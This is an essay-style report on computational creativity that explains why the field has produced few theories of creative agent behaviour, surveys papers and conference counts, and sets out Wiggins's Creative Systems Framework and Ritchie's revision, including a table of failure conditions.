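# Why computational creativity has few theories of how creative agents behave, and which frameworks have been proposed

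## What computational creativity studies and what a theory of a creative agent should tell us

Computational creativity is the branch of artificial intelligence that builds and studies systems whose behaviour people would call creative. Its programs write poems and puns, paint, compose music, design games and propose theorems. Some have found an audience outside the laboratory. Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, describes the drawing program AARON, under development since the late 1960s and exhibited in major galleries around the world. Colton and Wiggins (2012), in *Computational Creativity*, mention theorems by the program HR that appeared in the mathematical literature, and a board game by the program Ludi that people have bought.

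Theories of how such systems behave are much rarer than the systems. In *A General Framework for Describing Creative Agents*, Velardo and Vallati (2016) complained that few studies had analysed the behaviour of creative agents theoretically, and that existing frameworks were vague and hard to use. The field does want such theories. In its 2026 *Full Papers* call, the International Conference on Computational Creativity asks for frameworks for "describing and analysing" alongside models and principles.

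In this report, a creative agent, or creative system, is a system that generates artefacts and has some way of evaluating them. An artefact can be physical or conceptual, such as a painting or a theorem. Velardo and Vallati call a program that generates artefacts without evaluating them merely a "generative system", because it has no information about how good its products are.

### Definitions that depend on an observer

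Colton and Wiggins define computational creativity as the philosophy, science and engineering of systems that take on particular responsibilities and thereby "exhibit behaviours that unbiased observers would deem to be creative". The word "responsibilities" excludes tools such as Photoshop, because a system has to do some of the creative work itself, for instance by developing an aesthetic measure and judging its own pictures with it. The definition specifies unbiased observers because many people already believe that machines cannot create, and so credit the programmer. Colton and Wiggins deliberately left value out of the definition because a system might invent its own standards.

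*A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems* (Wiggins, 2006) gives an older definition. It adapts a common definition of artificial intelligence, doing what would require intelligence if a human did it, by replacing intelligence with creativity. It defines computational creativity as the study and support, by computational means, of behaviour that people would call creative if a human showed it. This definition covers both natural and artificial systems. It uses human behaviour as the standard, whereas the 2012 definition leaves room for systems that create in ways quite unlike ours.

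Both definitions rely on a person to judge whether something is creative. *Evaluating AI Musical Creativity* (2026) objects that this makes the 2012 definition subjective, with no objective characteristics that one could check in the artefact. Colin Johnson, a computer scientist at the University of Kent, asks which humans set the standard, given how many styles of human creativity there are. The best defence of the human standard is in Ritchie's *Some Empirical Criteria for Attributing Creativity to a Computer Program* (2007). Ritchie argues that "creative" is an ordinary word that people first used of other people, so a technical definition that strays far from that usage will be about some other concept. Ritchie adds that if we took our idea of creativity from machines, any claim about whether machines are creative would risk being circular.

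An observer-based definition seems right for marking out the subject, but we can't infer from it how a particular program will behave. *Creativity Reconsidered* (2026) reports that generative AI routinely produces outputs that both laypeople and experts judge creative. This is strong evidence that these systems meet the definition, but it doesn't help us predict what they will produce next.

### Novelty, value, surprise and typicality

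Wiggins found the word "creativity" so overloaded that he tried to avoid it and use narrower terms. He defines novelty as the property an artefact has when nothing like it existed before in the context where the agent made it, and value as whatever makes the artefact desirable in that context. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) write in *On the Creativity of AI Agents* that every definition of creativity includes some version of this pair, such as originality and effectiveness or novelty and usefulness.

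Value is harder to define than novelty. Lamb, Brown and Clarke (2018), in *Evaluating Computational Creativity*, discuss whether van Gogh became creative after death, since his contemporaries ignored paintings that later generations prized, and whether a terrorist who thinks of a new and effective method of attack is creative. One psychologist they discuss, Robert Weisberg, would drop value and define creativity as intentional novelty. Lamb and colleagues keep value, and advise researchers to specify the audience for whom the products should be valuable. Defining value is also a practical problem for anyone building a program. Boden (2004), in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, observes that programs which evolve pictures can easily transform them, but it is hard to state our aesthetic values clearly enough for the program to choose among the results, so a human usually chooses.

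Boden adds a third requirement, surprise. Wiggins argues, against some other researchers, that surprise is an emotion in the receiver rather than a property of the creative system. He attributes it either to the novelty of the output or, more cynically, to the discovery that the system could make anything of value at all. The same melody can surprise one listener and bore another, so a theory of the agent cannot predict surprise without a model of what the audience expects. Franceschelli and Musolesi, who think surprise is important, point to patent law, which requires an invention to be non-obvious to someone ordinarily skilled in the field. This fits Wiggins's view quite well, because the law defines non-obviousness relative to a specified receiver.

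Typicality is how clearly an artefact belongs to its kind. Philosophers tend to skip it because a human poet's output is normally poetry, but Ritchie argues that it has to be the first question about a program's output. A random string of letters, for example, is very likely new but is not a poem. When Ritchie was writing, poetry generators could not reliably produce texts that judges would accept as poems. Language models have made this much less of a problem, but typicality still conflicts with novelty, because the more an artefact differs from existing examples of its kind, the more doubtful it is that it belongs to that kind.

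### Boden's distinctions

Much of the theory in this field starts from two distinctions made by Margaret Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science.

One distinction concerns who an idea is new to. Boden imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* but compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare had the idea first, but the girl still had to think of it. Her idea is P-creative (P for "psychological"), meaning new to the person who has it. An idea is H-creative, or historically creative, if nobody has had it before. Wiggins notes that there are intermediate cases, since an idea can be old in one society and new in another. P-creativity is more useful for a theory of agents because it depends on the agent and its history, while H-creativity also depends on what everyone else has done.

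The other distinction concerns how the new idea comes about, and Boden names three ways:

- Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump.
- Exploratory creativity finds new things within an accepted style. AARON does this when it turns out thousands of line drawings that all follow the same drawing rules.
- Transformational creativity changes the rules of the style. Chemists had taken organic molecules to be strings of carbon atoms until Kekulé proposed that benzene was a ring, and the change opened up the whole of aromatic chemistry.

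Exploration and transformation both rely on the idea of a conceptual space, the set of artefacts that the current norms of a domain accept. Its rules are mostly implicit. Boden compares exploring a space to driving in the country with a map, where the side roads already existed even if the driver had never noticed them. Transforming the space is like redrawing the map, and it lets people have thoughts that the old style made impossible.

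Boden concedes that the boundary between exploratory and transformational creativity is soft. Any rule change, however trivial, allows something that was impossible before, so someone has to judge whether the change is fundamental or a "tweak", which Boden would count as exploration. Relying on such judgments is reasonable for an art historian, but it leaves a theorist with nothing to calculate, which is one reason Wiggins tried to restate the scheme formally as a kind of search.

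The informal scheme also doesn't predict very well which kind of creativity will be easy for machines. Boden judged in 2009 that combinational creativity was the hardest kind for AI, because apt combinations draw on a huge store of everyday and cultural knowledge. By 2026 Franceschelli and Musolesi were treating combinational and exploratory creativity as things that language-model agents could already do. Boden may well have been right about the need for knowledge, but training on enormous amounts of text then supplied much of it, and no one could have predicted this from a list of types of creativity.

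### Four places to look

In 1961 the education researcher Mel Rhodes collected 40 definitions of creativity and 16 of imagination, and grouped their themes under the headings person, process, product and press, where "press" means the environment that influences the creator and receives the work. In *Four PPPPerspectives on computational creativity in theory and in practice*, Jordanous (2016) applied the scheme to computational creativity and replaced "person" with "producer" to include software. For a program that writes poems, the producer is the program with its built-in abilities and traits, the process is the algorithm it runs, the product is the poem, and the environment includes its readers, any other poets it learns from and the culture they share.

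Jordanous went through the 41 papers at the field's 2015 conference and found that 21 considered the producer, 26 the process, 26 the product and 27 the environment. The field as a whole covered all four aspects, but many individual papers did not.

Researchers have argued most about whether to judge creativity by process or by product. Ritchie would judge a program only by its observable behaviour, chiefly its output, because we usually judge human artists without access to their minds. He also argues that if we build a favoured mechanism into the definition of creativity, we can no longer ask which mechanisms lead to it. Simon Colton argues that process matters, using a thought experiment, reported by Jordanous, about two nearly identical paintings of dots. In one, the artist placed the dots at random, and in the other, their positions represent the artist's friendships. Colton expects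 buyers to prefer the second. Jordanous reasonably questions whether this preference is about creativity or just about appeal.

Franceschelli and Musolesi distinguish "functionalist" creativity, which we can see in the outputs, from "ontological" creativity, which also requires the right process, person and social setting. They think language-model agents have a good deal of the functionalist kind but lack important parts of the ontological kind, such as intrinsic motivation.

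Wanting a theory of behaviour does not require settling this dispute. Such a theory should predict the products from a description of the producer, its process and its environment.

### Deriving behaviour and scoring output

A theoretical analysis of a creative agent's behaviour derives what the agent can produce, will fail to produce, or will change from a description of the agent. A deliberately feeble example from Colton and Wiggins illustrates this. They imagine a poetry program that changes one word at random in a carefully written template. Its programmer reads the results and publishes perhaps one poem in a thousand.

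Suppose the template has 20 words and the program draws replacements from a vocabulary of 5,000. Each of the 20 positions can take 4,999 other words, so the program can write 20 × 4,999 = 99,980 different poems. Any two of them agree in at least 18 positions, and none differs from the template in more than one. If one in a thousand is worth publishing, the program can write only about a hundred good poems, however long it runs. It will also never change its style, because no part of it rewrites the template or the vocabulary.

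If every variant is equally likely, then after roughly 69,000 runs each new poem has an even chance of being a repeat, and after about 1.2 million runs the program will probably have written everything it can. Velardo and Vallati call this sort of system a "finite generator" because it appears creative only until it has produced all its possible artefacts. Even with a memory and a rule against repeats, the program would print each of the 99,980 poems once and then search forever without printing another.

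A researcher could instead score the output by collecting some of the poems and asking judges how typical they are as poems and how good they are. Fifty poems drawn at random would contain a repeat only about 1% of the time, so the sample would rarely show that the supply was limited, although judges who read several would surely notice the template. The scores might be high, since a skilled human wrote nearly all of every poem. If the programmer had picked the sample, the scores would be higher still, but they would largely measure the programmer's taste. The description of the program shows that it has no means of evaluation, so by the definition above, only the program and programmer together make a creative agent.

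Scoring poems can tell us things that analyzing the template cannot. The figure of one good poem in a thousand, for example, came from a person reading poems. Both kinds of work are needed, but the field has put far more into scoring. *Creativity in AI as Emergence from Domain-Limited Generative Models* (2026) finds that the usual criteria still treat creativity as an observable property of outputs rather than as a computational process to model.

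The template program is easy to analyse because one sentence describes it completely. Franceschelli and Musolesi attempt the same kind of derivation for language-model agents. They argue that because a language model samples from a probability distribution learned from human text, an agent built on one can combine and explore but cannot transform a conceptual space. The argument has the right form for a theory, since it moves from a description of the agent to a claim about what the agent will fail to do. The conclusion is doubtful, however, because a language model gives every sequence of words in its vocabulary a nonzero probability unless the sampling method cuts off unlikely words, so no text is strictly out of its reach. The argument can at most show that transformative work is improbable. Showing even that would require knowing how the model distributes probability, which is far harder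 to work out for a model with billions of parameters than for a template with 20 words.

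## Why the field built many systems and few theories of their behaviour

Velardo and Vallati complained in 2016 that few researchers had analysed creative agents theoretically, but they did not count any studies. They also called the existing frameworks vague, hard to use and "anthropocentric", by which they mean that a framework fits only what humans can perceive and judge. They add that these frameworks rarely let anyone study societies of interacting creative agents, which is one purpose of their own framework.

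These charges don't all apply to the same work. Velardo and Vallati themselves write that Boden's concepts lack a precise formal statement and that Wiggins supplied one. Wiggins's version, the Creative Systems Framework (CSF), defines its terms in set theory, so it is hardly vague. But Ventura (2026), in *A Process-centric Analysis of Modern Generative AI As Computational Creativity*, finds it too abstract to turn directly into a working program.

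The charge of anthropocentrism is partly right, because Wiggins's definition of the field takes human behaviour as its standard. But as Lahikainen, Ady and Guckelsberger point out in *Creativity and Markov Decision Processes* (2024), neither Boden's theory nor the Creative Systems Framework assumes any specifically human mental faculty.

### What two surveys counted

In *Evaluating Evaluation*, Jordanous (2011) tried to find every paper that presented a computational system and described it as creative. Jordanous searched the academic databases Web of Knowledge and Scopus for phrases such as "computational creativity" and "creative system", then added papers from journal special issues and the field's recent conferences and workshops. The final set contained 75 papers.

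Of these papers, 69% stated criteria for evaluation and 55% gave details of an evaluation. Only 35% aimed mainly to evaluate creativity, while 43% aimed mainly to evaluate something else, such as the quality or accuracy of the output. Independent judges assessed a third of the systems. Only 15% compared their system with any other, and 11%, about eight papers, compared it with a system built by other researchers.

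Methods for evaluating creativity existed, but only 18 papers applied one. Six used Simon Colton's "creative tripod", a test of whether a system shows skill, appreciation and imagination, and four used Ritchie's criteria. No other method appeared in more than one paper. Alison Pease, Daniel Winterstein and Colton had published a set of formal tests in 2001 that researchers often cited but seldom used. Jordanous suggests this may be because the formulae were so densely packed, which somewhat supports the criticism that the field's formal tools were hard to use.

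*Application Domains Considered in Computational Creativity* (Loughran and O’Neill, 2017) examines what the field's papers were about. Loughran and O’Neill sorted 353 papers from the field's workshops and conferences between 2004 and 2016 by hand into 16 categories, including one for papers with no application. Music was the largest single category, although language overtook it once they merged stories, poetry, humour and analogy. Papers on logic, mathematics and science were rare, which surprised Loughran and O’Neill because Boden and others had often illustrated creativity with scientific discoveries. Most papers discussed their ideas in terms of a particular domain, even when they didn't describe a system.

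These figures don't prove the 2016 complaint, because they measure other things. Jordanous looked only at papers that presented a system, so we can't use the survey to work out how common papers with a theorem and no program were. Loughran and O’Neill sorted papers by subject, which doesn't tell us how many were theoretical, since a paper on any subject, including music, can be. There can also be evaluation without theory, or theory without evaluation, as the template poetry program shows.

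Jordanous's figures do support the weaker claim that researchers had very little shared evidence to test a theory against. Someone who predicted in 2011 that one type of program would repeat itself sooner than another would have found only about eight papers in 75 that compared a system with somebody else's. Most likely none of those measured repetition.

### Definitions, observers and circularity

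Velardo and Vallati, Jordanous, and Loughran and O’Neill all remark that creativity has no agreed definition. This is a good explanation for the lack of standard evaluation. As Jordanous says, if we can't identify what being creative involves, we have no benchmark or ground truth to measure a system against.

It explains the lack of theory much less well. We can work out what the template program will write without deciding whether it is creative. A formal framework doesn't have to settle what counts as valuable either. In the CSF, the analyst supplies the value function, so two people who disagree about what makes a good poem can use the same framework with different functions. Jordanous similarly proposes that researchers evaluating a system should say what they take creativity to mean in their domain, derive standards from that and test the system against them. This gives up on a universal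 definition, but other people can still see what a researcher has claimed and check it.

A more serious difficulty is that the usual definitions of creativity include an observer. If a system is creative when people would deem it so, nobody can derive its creativity from a description of the system alone. Loughran and O'Neill ask whether a computer can be creative if there is nobody there to call it creative. Observers are also hard to model. Jordanous notes that people disagree about what is creative and can seldom explain their judgments. Some are reluctant to credit a machine with creativity, while enthusiastic researchers may credit it with too much.

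The best reply is to separate what the agent does from what people make of it. Suppose a program picks one of 1,000 melodies with equal probability. A listener who already knows 100 of them has a 90% chance of hearing something new, and a listener who knows 900 has a 10% chance. The same theory of the program covers both cases, with one added number for how many of the melodies the listener knows. Taste would be far harder to model than which melodies someone has heard, so predictions about who will like the output are likely to be poor, but that difficulty doesn't prevent anyone from predicting the output itself.

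Ritchie's warning against building a favoured mechanism into the definition of creativity may also have discouraged theories of process. For example, if we define a creative agent as one that evaluates its own work, no experiment could find a creative agent that doesn't. Judging programs by their output, as Ritchie preferred, avoids this circularity but can't explain why a program produced that output.

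A simple solution is to include the mechanism in the model but not in the measure. A researcher can describe two agents, one with self-evaluation and one without, and measure the novelty and value of their products in the same way. The claim that self-evaluation helps could then turn out to be false. The warning therefore applies to definitions of creativity, and a theory of behaviour can respect it and still include mechanisms.

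Loughran and O'Neill describe another circular problem, which is harder to escape. Researchers define a creative system by its behaviour, but they see that behaviour only in the artefacts the system makes in one domain, and they evaluate those artefacts by that domain's standards. Yet they maintain that creativity does not depend on the domain. Loughran and O'Neill would rather measure the leap from a system's knowledge to its output, though they admit they don't know how.

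### Building one program at a time

According to Ventura, early creative systems were ad hoc and spread across many domains. This made it hard for researchers to build on each other's results. A program that assembles stories from plot events shares almost no parts with one that arranges musical notes, so what its builder learned about how it fails would be of little use to someone building a music program. Researchers could not easily switch domains either, because each requires new expertise before they can start experimenting. Loughran and O'Neill compare the result to narrow AI. AlphaGo could beat world-class players at Go but do nothing else, and similarly, a music program that people call creative cannot recognise the creativity in a joke.

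Arguably, this variety should have led to more theory, because it created a need for a common language. Ventura thinks it did, and presents the proposals of Ritchie, Wiggins and others as responses to that need. Loughran and O'Neill welcome new domains and would not want to restrict them, in case one has more to teach us about creativity than another. Working in one domain also doesn't prevent anyone from having a theory of it. Someone who writes a grammar for jazz melodies, for example, could derive which melodies it allows. Specialisation therefore explains the shortage of general theories better than it explains why builders so seldom analysed their own programs.

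The most likely explanation is that researchers did not need a theory to publish. Jordanous describes many builders of creative systems as working the way artists do. They produce a system, show it to an audience and judge its worth by the reaction. The organisers of the field's main conference accepted this kind of work as a contribution in its own right. In the preface to the *Proceedings of the Eighth International Conference on Computational Creativity* (2017), Goel, Jordanous and Pease list the five categories of paper invited that year. One was for descriptions of systems and resources, and another was for uses of creative software in a cultural setting. Theorists could submit technical papers that addressed hypotheses about creative behaviour, but researchers who had built an interesting program did not have to attach a hypothesis to it.

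The field is also small. The 2026 conference had 84 registered attendees (Association for Computational Creativity, 2026). Even if a community of this size put much of its effort into theory, it would produce only a handful of theoretical papers a year.

### Theories from psychology and tools from AI

Researchers could have borrowed a theory of the creative process from psychology, but many of those theories are hard to apply to programs. In 1926 Graham Wallas divided the creation of an artefact into four stages: preparation, incubation, illumination and verification. Preparation and verification are easy to describe in a program. Incubation, when a person stops thinking about a problem and the mind continues to work on it unconsciously, has no obvious counterpart in a program that does nothing between runs. Lahikainen and colleagues find that many theories of the process, from Wallas's to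 ones published in the past few years, assume human features such as attention or unconscious reasoning. They consider Boden's theory a notable exception, and think it unsurprising that it became the most popular process theory in computational creativity.

This plausibly explains why the field depends so heavily on Boden, but the obstacle is less general than it sounds. Velardo and Vallati mention Geneplore, a model by the psychologist Ronald Finke in which a person generates rough ideas and then refines them. Programs have generated and tested candidates since AI began, so at least the outline of Geneplore would carry over fairly easily. Someone turning it into a program would still have to specify what generates the candidates and what the tests are, and psychological theories rarely go into that much detail.

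The field's own formal frameworks have a different problem, which is that they are hard to apply consistently. Engineers almost never describe an AI system in the terms of the CSF, so anyone applying it must first decide which part of the system corresponds to which part of the framework. Lahikainen and colleagues warn that this takes effort and expertise, and that different people may do it differently. They identified eleven candidate translations into the CSF for Markov decision processes, the standard model of an agent that chooses actions to earn rewards. Two researchers who chose different translations could reach different conclusions about the same agent.

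Unfamiliar formalism can't be the only reason people neglect the frameworks, because people who know them well neglect them too. Ventura lists seven papers from 2023 to 2025 that evaluate the creativity of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind current chatbots and image generators. None of the seven uses the field's earlier work on process, even though Ventura is an author of two of them and had proposed two process frameworks, in 2016 and 2017. The likely reason is that researchers can collect ratings of a model's output quickly, whereas they have to do a lot of interpretation before they can learn anything from a framework.

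### Trained models

Early creative programs mostly followed symbolic rules that a person could read. Researchers have since moved to systems that learn from data, and nobody can tell how such a system will behave by reading its billions of learned numbers. Loughran and O'Neill suspect that this shift affected even the choice of subject, because a statistical model offers little explanation of what it does, which matters a good deal for a logical problem but less for a painting. Their survey of domains can't confirm this.

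Opacity doesn't explain the whole gap, because the shortage of theory existed before trained models made it worse. Jordanous published the survey in 2011, before neural networks took over the field, and many of the systems in it had rules that someone could have analysed. Velardo and Vallati also wrote years before large language models became common.

Opacity doesn't rule out theory either. We can't interpret the learned numbers, but we know how a model generates text or images and what its training rewards. Ventura writes out the generation and training procedures as short algorithms and reasons from them. For instance, Ventura concludes that such systems are "minimally creative" by design because training penalises them for departing from their training data. Franceschelli and Musolesi similarly reason from how a language model samples its words. Such arguments can establish tendencies,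 but they are weaker than the arithmetic for the template program because they leave out the learned numbers, which account for most of the difference between a good model and a bad one. For example, a model penalised for departing from the data also learns patterns general enough to produce sentences that appear nowhere in the data, and we have to test it to find out how far this goes.

Trained models have also weakened one of the practical motives for theory. When builders wrote rules by hand, they needed at least a rough idea of how jokes or melodies work before a program could produce any. With trained models, they no longer do. Tony Veale, who has built creative language systems for many years, writes in an abstract in the Association for Computational Creativity's *Accepted Papers* for 2025 that generative AI may already meet a popular definition of computational creativity without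 embodying any explicit theory of it. This weakening may well be the most lasting effect of trained models on the field, because better tools for interpreting neural networks would not reverse it.

### How much theory the field publishes now

Whether the complaint still holds depends on what counts as theory. The International Conference on Computational Creativity, the main venue devoted to the subject, is the obvious place to check.

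A strict count of theory papers would include only those that prove a general result about creative systems or processes. Judging by their abstracts, one of the 51 papers accepted in 2025 did this, a short paper by Samuel Schapiro, Jonah Black and Lav Varshney about which changes to a scientific theory have the most potential to transform it.

A looser count would include any paper whose main contribution is a general account, formal measure or theoretical analysis of creative systems, even if it proves nothing. This adds four papers from 2025:

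- a framework for how people and AI share control when they create together, which Alayt Issak and colleagues based on a review of 172 papers
- measures of creative behaviour in image generators
- an analysis of how computational systems reason from observations to explanations, and why this falls short of producing creative hypotheses
- Ori Amir's estimate of how many jokes are possible in English

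Amir's paper is the closest to the arithmetic about the template program. Amir estimates that there are at least 500 million to 50 billion possible jokes, more than a language model's training data could hold, and infers that a model has the potential to tell new ones. The inference is sound, but it only concerns how many jokes are left to find, and a model with billions available could still keep telling the same few.

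The Association for Computational Creativity's *Accepted Papers* for 2026 lists 66 titles without abstracts, so any count from it is rougher. Six to eight of them look theoretical. Ventura's process analysis clearly does, and Omar Aguilar and Anthony Aguirre's rules for how concepts form in theoretical physics probably do. Atticus Sims's *Theory as Architecture*, which won the best paper award, is doubtful because, judging by its subtitle, its thesis is about how people should build AI art systems rather than how such systems behave. For comparison, at least three of the 34 titles on the contents page from 2017, the year after the complaint, look theoretical. One is a minimal model of creative agency by Christian Guckelsberger, Christoph Salge and Colton, who call it non-anthropocentric.

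| Conference | Papers | Basis of the count | Theoretical on a loose reading | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 34 | titles | 3 | 9% |
| 2025 | 51 | abstracts | 5 | 10% |
| 2026 | 66 | titles | 6 to 8 | 9–12% |

These numbers are small, and the category's boundaries are unclear. Two more papers from 2025 could also count: one offers a theoretical framework for fairness as a creative resource, and the other presents a new method for blending concepts and discusses its suitability partly in theoretical terms. Including them would raise that year's share to 14%. Judging papers by their titles can also lead to errors in either direction. Still, many papers would have to be misclassified for the true share to be a third rather than a tenth, and there is no sign that the share has grown much since 2017.

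Conference programmes suggest that theory has, if anything, become less visible. Loughran and O'Neill's list of past sessions includes two on theoretical issues in 2005, "Theory of creativity" in 2008 and "Models of creativity" in 2016. None of the eleven paper sessions in the Association for Computational Creativity's *Conference Program* (2025) has such a name. The organisers put the paper by Schapiro, Black and Varshney under "Graph-based Approaches", with papers on a writing interface and dance duets. Session names are weak evidence, though, because Loughran and O'Neill found that music had no session of its own in 2012 or 2016, despite being the second most common domain in both years.

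At the 2025 conference, Dan Brown, Luís Espírito Santo and Kazjon Grace ran a half-day workshop that they hoped would "strengthen the role of theory in CC" (Association for Computational Creativity, 2025). They argue that formal work can produce insights that practical limits on space, running time and data would otherwise prevent. The invitation, *Workshop on Information Theory & Computational Creativity @ ICCC 2025* (Espírito-Santo, 2025), describes the event as a part of the conference devoted entirely to theoretical computer science.

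A count of one conference's papers misses work published elsewhere, such as the 2026 preprint in which Franceschelli and Musolesi analyse language-model agents. The share of theoretical work among preprints is hard to calculate because there is no clear line between creativity research and general machine learning research, and so no obvious total to divide by. Some theoretical work clearly exists outside the conference, but there is no good estimate of how much.

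So Velardo and Vallati's complaint about numbers still holds ten years later, at least for the field's main conference. The recent theory also draws on a narrow set of ideas. Lahikainen and colleagues work from the CSF, which formalises Boden's ideas. Ventura's four frameworks date from between 2006 and 2017, and two derive from Boden's ideas through Wiggins. Schapiro, Black and Varshney combine Boden's ideas with Thomas Kuhn's account of scientific revolutions. If Boden's picture of creativity as movement through a conceptual space poorly described how trained models work, much of this theory would need rebuilding.

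## Describing a creative agent as a search and deriving how it can fail

The Creative Systems Framework (CSF) turns Boden's picture of movement through a conceptual space into a search problem. AI researchers have long described problem-solving programs as searches. A program starts from some state, has a rule for getting from one state to others, and keeps a list, called an agenda, of states to work on next. In the CSF, the states are finished or unfinished ideas and artefacts, all of which Wiggins calls concepts. The analyst specifies which concepts are possible, which belong to the domain, which are good, and how the agent gets from one to another. These four specifications let us derive several ways the agent can fail.

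### The universe and the three rules

Wiggins starts with a universe, U, which contains every possible concept exactly once. Because it includes unfinished concepts, such as half a melody, it also includes the empty concept, written ⊤, which is like a blank page. Boden's theory has no explicit universe, but Wiggins argues that it needs one. If a conceptual space contained every possible concept, exploring it could in principle find any of them, and transforming it would add nothing. An analyst could limit the universe to one domain, such as music, but Wiggins prefers not to because this would rule out ideas that come from other domains by analogy.

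Three rules describe the agent and its domain:

- The acceptability rule, N, scores each concept from 0 to 1 for how far it counts as an example of the domain.
- The value rule, V, scores each concept from 0 to 1 for how good it is.
- The search rule, Q, determines which concepts the agent moves to from the ones it already has.

*Computational Creativity and Live Algorithms* (Wiggins and Forth, 2018) illustrates the rules with the task of harmonising German hymn tunes in the style of J. S. Bach. N defines what counts as a harmonisation of the tune, and V defines which harmonisations are good. A first-year music student and Bach can both write a harmonisation that satisfies N, but the student's will rarely score as well on V. The two composers also differ in Q, because Bach could see a good solution with little conscious effort, while the student has to work it out step by step.

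Boden did not clearly separate the rules that determine what belongs to a space from the rules for producing things in it. When the two are separated, an agent may be unable to reach some concepts that belong to the space, and may reach others that don't. Most of the failures that Wiggins defines depend on one of these possibilities.

Separating N from V also departs from Boden. As Lahikainen and colleagues point out, Boden describes a conceptual space as a way of thinking that a social group is familiar with and values, which suggests that everything in it is valuable by default. In the CSF, a poem can count as a sonnet even if it is terrible. This seems the better choice, since otherwise we could not describe an agent that has mastered a form but produces nothing worth reading.

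### Ritchie's four-part version

Wiggins's original system had seven parts: the universe, the three rules, a symbolic language for writing the rules, and two interpreters for turning the written rules into functions. *A closer look at creativity as search* (Ritchie, 2012) reduced these to four, (P, N, V, Q). Ritchie's letters N, V and Q stand for norms, value and quest.

P is the subset of U containing the concepts that are possible for this particular system. For a program that writes poems, P could be all finite sequences of words and punctuation. N and V are functions that give every member of P a number from 0 to 1. Q takes N and V as inputs and produces a function, q, that turns one list of concepts into another. Each application of q is one step of the search. Because N and V are inputs to Q, an analyst can describe two agents that follow the same strategy, such as "keep the ten best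 and alter each of them", but have different tastes.

Ritchie's example is McGonagall, a program that writes poems with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and selects candidates. P is the set of possible texts, N is the program's grammar, and V scores a text on its rhythm and how close it comes to an intended message. Q is the genetic algorithm, which keeps an ordered list of candidates and starts each cycle from it.

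Two more definitions complete the description of an exploring agent. The conceptual space, C, is the set of concepts in P whose N score exceeds a threshold α:

C = {c in P : N(c) > α}

The valued concepts are similarly those whose V score exceeds a threshold β. Wiggins set both thresholds at 0.5. The reachable concepts are those that appear in any of the lists B, q(B), q(q(B)) and so on, where B is the agent's starting list. Stopping after m applications of q gives the concepts reachable within m steps.

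Ritchie's version repairs several faults in Wiggins's original. Ritchie's P can help define a particular system, whereas a truly universal set can't, because it is the same for every system. Wiggins's formula for the reachable concepts also had a small error, in that it collected lists of concepts instead of the concepts themselves. Wiggins's search always starts from the empty concept and runs forever, while Ritchie's can start from any set and run for any number of steps, which is closer to how programs run. Ritchie calls whatever the agent reaches beyond its starting set its "discoveries".

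Ritchie also makes the symbolic language optional, which greatly simplifies the mathematics, but the four-part version doesn't specify how the agent stores its rules. This doesn't matter while the agent only explores, but an agent that rewrites its rules needs some representation of them to work on.

### Changing the rules as a search one level up

Wiggins's main theoretical claim is that transformational creativity is exploratory creativity at a higher level, called the meta-level. For example, the same framework describes an exploratory agent searching through poems and a transformational agent searching through rules for poems.

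In Ritchie's version, each concept at the meta-level is a triple (N, V, Q), which amounts to a complete exploring agent. The meta-level has its own three rules, which determine which triples are acceptable agents, which are good, and how to get from one triple to another. Wiggins's original meta-level searched through expressions in the symbolic language, but Wiggins did not explain how one expression could represent three rules, or how a search that only rated possible agents would produce a new one. Ritchie calls an agent a revision of an earlier one if the two differ and the meta-level search can reach the new agent from the earlier one. A revision is a transformation if N has changed.

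This meta-level is far larger than the level below it. With only 27 possible concepts, there are 2^27, or about 134 million, conceptual spaces, before counting the choices of V or Q.

Wiggins distinguishes changes to N from changes to Q. Kekulé's benzene ring is an N-transformation, because it changed which structures chemists accepted. They still judged a structure by whether it explained the chemical data, and the ring did this better. To illustrate Q-transformation, Wiggins compares an expert organist, who can harmonise a chorale convincingly at first sight, with a beginner who struggles to do it at all. Both follow the same rules of style, so as the beginner improves, Q changes but N does not.

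*A Framework for Description, Analysis and Comparison of Creative Systems* (Wiggins, 2019) uses the CSF to describe the development of art music from the tenth century to the twentieth. Wiggins thinks that only a change to N counts as a paradigm shift, even if a small one, because N represents what a community agrees on, while Q is one person's technique. But a community need not adopt such a change. Many composers kept writing tonal harmony long after modernism arrived, which Wiggins attributes to differences in what they valued.

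Boden considered transformation the greater achievement, but Wiggins argues that it isn't always. Suppose one agent searches a vast space without changing any of its rules and finds a valuable concept that almost no other agent would have found. Suppose another agent changes N, and this adds exactly one concept to the space. Unless that concept is remarkable in itself, it is hard to see why the second agent has achieved more. Boden's scheme also did not cover the case in which the concept was in the space all along but the agent had to change Q to reach it. Someone who sees only the finished work often can't tell which of these happened.

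The argument shows that a transformation can be trivial, but not that transformations are typically no more significant than explorations. Kekulé's ring, for example, opened up a whole branch of chemistry rather than adding one molecule. To compare the two kinds of creativity properly, we would need a measure of how much a change of rules alters the space. Ritchie's definition doesn't provide one, and Ritchie concedes that it counts a change to the status of a single concept as a transformation. *Transformational Creativity in Science* (Schapiro, Black and Varshney, 2025) offers an answer for scientific theories by representing a theory as a graph and proving that changes to its axioms have the most potential to transform it. It is less clear how to apply this to painting or music, where nobody has a list of the axioms.

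Wiggins still considers transformation special because it requires a kind of self-awareness. An agent can search through possible rules only if it can represent its own. Wiggins calls an agent that breaks its rules by accident and gets a good result "serendipitous" rather than transformational.

A transformation also has to be valuable, which Wiggins defines as making available at least one new concept that the agent's existing V values. Wiggins's formula doesn't require the concept to be new, so an agent that had already produced one good poem could make a pointless change to its rules and still meet the condition. The condition also keeps V fixed, and Wiggins and Forth leave changes to V for future work. There is reason for caution, because an agent that could freely rewrite V could fix any lack of inspiration by changing V to value whatever it already makes.

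### Uninspiration and aberration

Boden seems to assume that agents either stay inside their conceptual space or change it deliberately. Wiggins thinks real agents don't always behave this way, and defines two groups of conditions: uninspiration, in which there are no valued concepts where the agent needs them, and aberration, in which the agent reaches concepts outside its conceptual space. Wiggins suggests a remedy for each.

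| Condition | Definition | Wiggins's remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Hopeless uninspiration | Nothing in the universe is valued | The designer must intervene |
| Conceptual uninspiration | Nothing in the conceptual space is valued | Change N, or possibly V |
| Generative uninspiration | Nothing the agent can reach is valued | Change Q, and perhaps N |
| Perfect aberration | The agent reaches concepts outside the space, and all of them are valued | Extend N to accept them |
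| Productive aberration | Only some of the concepts reached outside the space are valued | Extend N to accept those, and change Q to avoid the others |
| Pointless aberration | None of the concepts reached outside the space are valued | Change Q to avoid them |

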